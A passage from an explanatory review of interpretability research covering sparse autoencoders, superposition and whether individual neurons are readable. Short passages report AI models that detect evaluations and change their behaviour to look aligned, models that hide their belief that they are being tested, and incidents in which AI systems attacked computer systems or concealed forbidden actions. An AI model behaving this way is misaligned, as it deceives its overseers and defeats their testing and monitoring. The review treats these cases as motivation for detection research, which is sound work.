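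Wu and colleagues concluded that even simple baselines were better than sparse autoencoders. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. It also beat LoRA, a method that adapts a model by training a small number of extra weights, so the success of prompting doesn't show a weakness specific to sparse autoencoders.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that the benchmark had underestimated sparse autoencoders, partly because of how its creators had chosen features. They matched features to the topic tags on posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, rather than relying on the usual labels written by language models. They also dropped features that had little effect on the model's output and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. With these changes, steering with SAE features nearly matched LoRA but still fell short of prompting.

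This method needs labelled data, and a large part of the appeal of sparse autoencoders was that they didn't need any. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, which favours concepts that the dictionary captures well. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may not find such a good match. Still, the results suggest that the dictionaries contained better directions than AxBench had used, so the original failure is mainly evidence against one way of using SAE features.

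### Whether the features belong to the model

If a sparse autoencoder finds the features a model uses, training it again should give the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random starting values. They counted two features as a match only if their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

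Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, shared only 30 per cent of their features. For a smaller model, Pythia-160M, the figure was 42 per cent. When the researchers trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, so each run was missing meaningful features that appeared in another.

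More compute doesn't reliably make features more reproducible. Longer training made dictionaries more alike, but increasing their size made them less alike. The older autoencoders, which penalized feature strengths, were also more consistent than TopK autoencoders, even though TopK gives better reconstructions. Researchers could therefore improve reconstruction, their usual measure of quality, while making the features less reproducible.

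Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE dictionary is one useful way of dividing up a model's activations and shouldn't be taken as a complete list of what the model uses. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues later found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) that the disagreement between runs was less serious than it appears from the percentages. The features that reappear across runs account for most of an SAE's ability to rebuild activations and predict text. The others have little effect individually, and groups of them often cover the same small region of activation space in each run. For example, two autoencoders can find the same plane but describe it with different pairs of directions.

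This is a problem for the idea that every feature has one correct direction, but superposition doesn't strictly depend on it. Olah had argued in July 2024 that some features might have several dimensions, and that most interpretability work could adapt easily as long as features still combined by addition. He wrote that it would be "back to the drawing board" if they didn't.

Another worry is that features can look meaningful while revealing little about the model. Bricken and colleagues had seen this when they shuffled their model's weights. In 2025 Heap and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing.

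Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, each decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. When a single feature had to identify a concept, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for normal ones. On a test of changing one fact without disturbing others, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

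The restricted directions can still learn a lot, so this comparison is less damaging than it looks. The main experiments used a space of 2,304 dimensions, where a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature. A direction that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting position can still turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with that feature.

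Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders with completely fixed decoder directions. These were clearly worse than normal autoencoders at reconstructing activations and changing facts, but in one comparison they identified concepts equally well, with both scoring 0.70. When there are tens of thousands of features to choose from, one may fit a concept by chance. The researchers said they were criticizing the tests and were not passing judgment on sparse autoencoders.

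Their experiment with artificial data is stronger evidence against the autoencoders themselves. They made each activation vector by adding about 20 of 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space. The data had superposition by design, so a failure to recover the features couldn't mean that superposition was the wrong theory.

When all the features were equally common, an autoencoder with TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while the other three types recovered almost none. When the researchers made some features much rarer than others, as they are in real models, all four types still accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent. Almost all the features they recovered were common, and they missed nearly all of the rarest.

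## Changed priorities and a dispute over superposition, late 2025 to 2026

Partly because of the disappointing tests of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its goal as well as its methods. On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had stopped aiming for near-complete reverse engineering of neural networks. It would instead pick problems that bear directly on whether artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) turns out well. It would measure its progress with "proxy tasks", objective tasks that researchers can attempt today and where success would be evidence of progress on the real goal.

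Sparse autoencoders were their case study in what goes wrong without such tasks. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations from a given number of active features, but nobody could say what a better score meant. Perfect reconstruction was unrealistic, and they couldn't tell how much error was acceptable. Looking back, they felt that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* they had learned little about whether the method could make any activation interpretable. Bricken and colleagues had already complained in 2023 that they lacked a good metric, and this team, though better resourced, had not solved that problem after months of engineering.

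The team learned more once it asked what the autoencoders were useful for. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said they did well when researchers had no idea what was happening in a model and needed hypotheses, but linear probes and simple steering worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

Nanda's favourite example of useful work came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0 per cent for misalignment on the company's existing tests, apparently because it could detect that it was being tested and adjusted its behaviour. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being in a test and on prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted that direction while the tests ran. The misalignment rate rose to about 8 per cent. The method did not require a dictionary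 of features, but someone had to suspect that the model could detect tests, whereas Olah had worried about features that nobody suspects.

Nanda and colleagues didn't rule out that complete reverse engineering would work with more time, and they didn't want everyone to stop trying. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to how the team now chose its projects. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and that researchers who demand such an account may steer away from the most important discoveries.

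### Anthropic turns to present-day safety

Anthropic also broadened its methods. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) replaced the list of feature strengths in an autoencoder with ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first reads an activation vector from the residual stream and writes a description of it. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. The researchers train the two models together by reinforcement learning, with a reward for accurate reconstruction.

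In 2023 Olah expected automated explanations to require a solution to superposition. The new method partly avoids this requirement by describing the whole vector at once, without first separating it into directions. But it doesn't list the model's features or explain how the model computed the vector.

The training also doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training anyway, and checked their main case studies with independent methods. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors used the descriptions to find cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with natural language autoencoders did better than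 the baselines, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

Meanwhile, work on sparse autoencoders continued. In June 2026 Anthropic published a note from its fellows programme by Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson on a variant called turn-averaged sparse autoencoders.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had historically tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models at other levels of abstraction.

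One reason was that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes bad behaviour harder to catch by reading what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason was a run of incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know what the model had been "thinking" at the time. Lindsey also wanted interpretability to help predict how training would affect a model's alignment.

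Anthropic's reasons were about urgency, and they would apply even if sparse autoencoders had worked perfectly. DeepMind's change of course, by contrast, was partly a judgement on the method.

### Were the founding examples misread?

Nick Cammarata, now at the AI startup Goodfire, raised a more basic challenge to the idea of superposition. He had worked with Olah on *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that introduced the idea through examples from an image model called InceptionV1. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that *Zoom In* had misread those examples. If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly, without first using a second network to untangle them.

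The most famous polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Nobody could see what these had in common, so the network seemed to be using one neuron for unrelated things to save space. Cammarata now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape that appears in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review.

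The other example matters more because it seemed to show superposition in operation. In 2019 Olah and Cammarata found a car feature whose connections spread into a set of dog neurons in a later layer. They concluded that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, which neurons in still later layers could read back out. Cammarata now says that none of those neurons read it. He never saw another circuit of this kind, and as far as he knows nobody has published one.

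A single bad example wouldn't refute the hypothesis, but Cammarata's retraining of InceptionV1 is better evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the model's size and training data the same but added later architectural improvements that help deep layers learn. He then found 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. The new model had no more neurons than the original, so if a shortage of neurons had made the layer hard to interpret, it should have stayed that way.

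He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts, not combinations of unrelated things. For example, one neuron represented many kinds of car, which larger versions divided among several neurons. The toy example of three features in two dimensions couldn't have shown this, because its features were independent of each other and the network had no related ones to merge.

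Cammarata proposes that much of the remaining polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron first detects one pattern and then adds others during training, each related to something it already detects. One neuron began with the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected two unrelated patterns.

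This differs from superposition in a way that researchers can use. If a network packs features together merely because they seldom interfere, knowing one of a neuron's functions gives almost no clue to the others, but if the functions grew out of each other, the neuron's history explains them. This explanation needs caution, because a few intermediate steps can connect almost any two concepts. Watching the neuron during training, as Cammarata did, provides much better evidence than inventing a connection afterwards.

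### What counts as one job

The essay reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Neurons in such models can take large negative values as well as large positive ones, so Cammarata counted each sign separately and called it a pole. He estimated that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

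In 2023, by contrast, the median neuron in the Anthropic paper had scored 0 out of 14. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Anthropic's model was tiny and its rater judged weak activations as well as strong ones. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentage depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what one counts as a single thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. His tool also listed seemingly unrelated functions for this neuron, which often turned out to be predictions that the next word was "boat". He advises readers not to put much weight on the exact score.

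Other researchers were less impressed by the essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* gives three of their reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understood less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture much. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and said that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

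Potts's objection was a fair one to make to an essay presented as a working hypothesis, and follow-up studies have since partly answered it. Hilton's is harder to address with studies of single neurons, because one can know what every neuron responds to without knowing how billions of connections between them produce an answer.

### Measuring the neurons

Some evidence already supported Cammarata. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. They also built a method for tracing circuits from neurons alone.

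Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published a technical companion to the essay on 10 November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small subnetworks, or experts. They proposed three ways that neurons could fail as units of analysis, and tested each.

To test whether single neurons matter much by themselves, they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each run. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9 per cent. They call this a modest effect, but OpenAI's work on GPT-4 had shown that small changes in loss can accompany large differences in ability.

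A neuron might also have too many functions to describe. Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's activations by which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had a single group, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second use for "Tornado".

Finally, two tests checked whether short descriptions of neurons were too vague to predict anything. AI agents had written the descriptions after running experiments on the neurons. In the first test, a language model given only a description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. In the second, it could estimate the neuron's strong activations token by token, well enough to repair 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The second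 test is more demanding, because random text is usually about something else and even a rough description will often pass the first.

These results also depend on which texts the researchers used. In a forum reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) pointed out that interpretability is supposed to help with behaviour nobody has seen before. They asked for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, patterns the model must learn within the prompt, and odd tokens that make models malfunction. A neuron that looks simple on ordinary text might have another use on such inputs, which is close to what Olah feared about rare features.

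On 23 November, two researchers with ties to Anthropic supported much of Goodfire's case using a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. The neuron's output explains the link, since in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John".

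In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This matters because a neuron always adds the same vector, which its activation can only stretch, shrink or reverse. If a neuron served two unrelated purposes with the same sign, its vector would have to include both every time. The finding depends on the tool they used to read these vectors, which could miss a second meaning.

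Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a single fact usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact. Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. They were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text. SAE features had also done worse than linear probes on this kind of task, but using neurons requires no separate training.

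The least favourable follow-up, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), appeared on 28 November. Goodfire's sparsity figures came from one model, so this study tested 23, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured how many neurons had to stay on per token to keep the loss from rising by more than Goodfire's 2.9 per cent. In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold. The number also rose in the other three families of dense models (those without experts).

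| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's figure also looks less impressive for the whole model. Tigges and colleagues had left alone a shared expert that processes every token. With that expert included, inneratom-ai calculated that their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons, not 7.8 per cent. A more efficient selection would need 12 per cent.

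Despite its title, this study doesn't test whether the neurons are readable, and the team plans to test the 90 per cent claim separately. Even if a model used 286,000 neurons on a token and each had a clear function, nobody could follow an explanation with that many parts. Getting from small parts to the whole is the last of Olah's five hurdles, and it gets harder with size even if Cammarata is right about the parts.

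### Clean neurons and a crowded residual stream

Even if every neuron responded to only one feature, superposition could still occur elsewhere in the model. In the 2022 toy network, for example, three features overlap in the two dimensions between input and output, yet when only one feature is active, only that feature's ReLU unit responds. The two dimensions correspond to a transformer's residual stream, and the ReLU units correspond to the neurons that read from it.

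This is more than a theoretical possibility in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each. All 458,752 neurons write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so at most 4,096 of their output vectors can be at right angles to each other. Many neurons may write nearly the same thing, so the neuron total isn't a count of features. But if even a twentieth of the neurons have distinct meanings, there are too many for each to have its own dimension.

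*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) takes roughly this position. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a model near its full capacity, but not in its neurons. The residual stream needs compression much more, and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. A network could use some of its neurons to correct the errors, but Linsefors doubts that this would be worthwhile. A Goodfire method that decomposes a model's parameters also provides some evidence. It found fewer working components in the MLP layers than there were neurons, whereas superposition there should produce more.

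If this is right, Cammarata's argument is strongest against the setting of *Towards Monosemanticity*, where Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoder on neurons, and weaker against the later work on Claude 3 Sonnet, which used the residual stream.

Readable neurons might not settle the dispute even within a layer of neurons. The neuron for non-English languages in Anthropic's one-layer model could well have a single broad function, which would make it clean by Cammarata's standards. But reading such neurons one at a time would not have revealed the model's more specific direction for Arabic.
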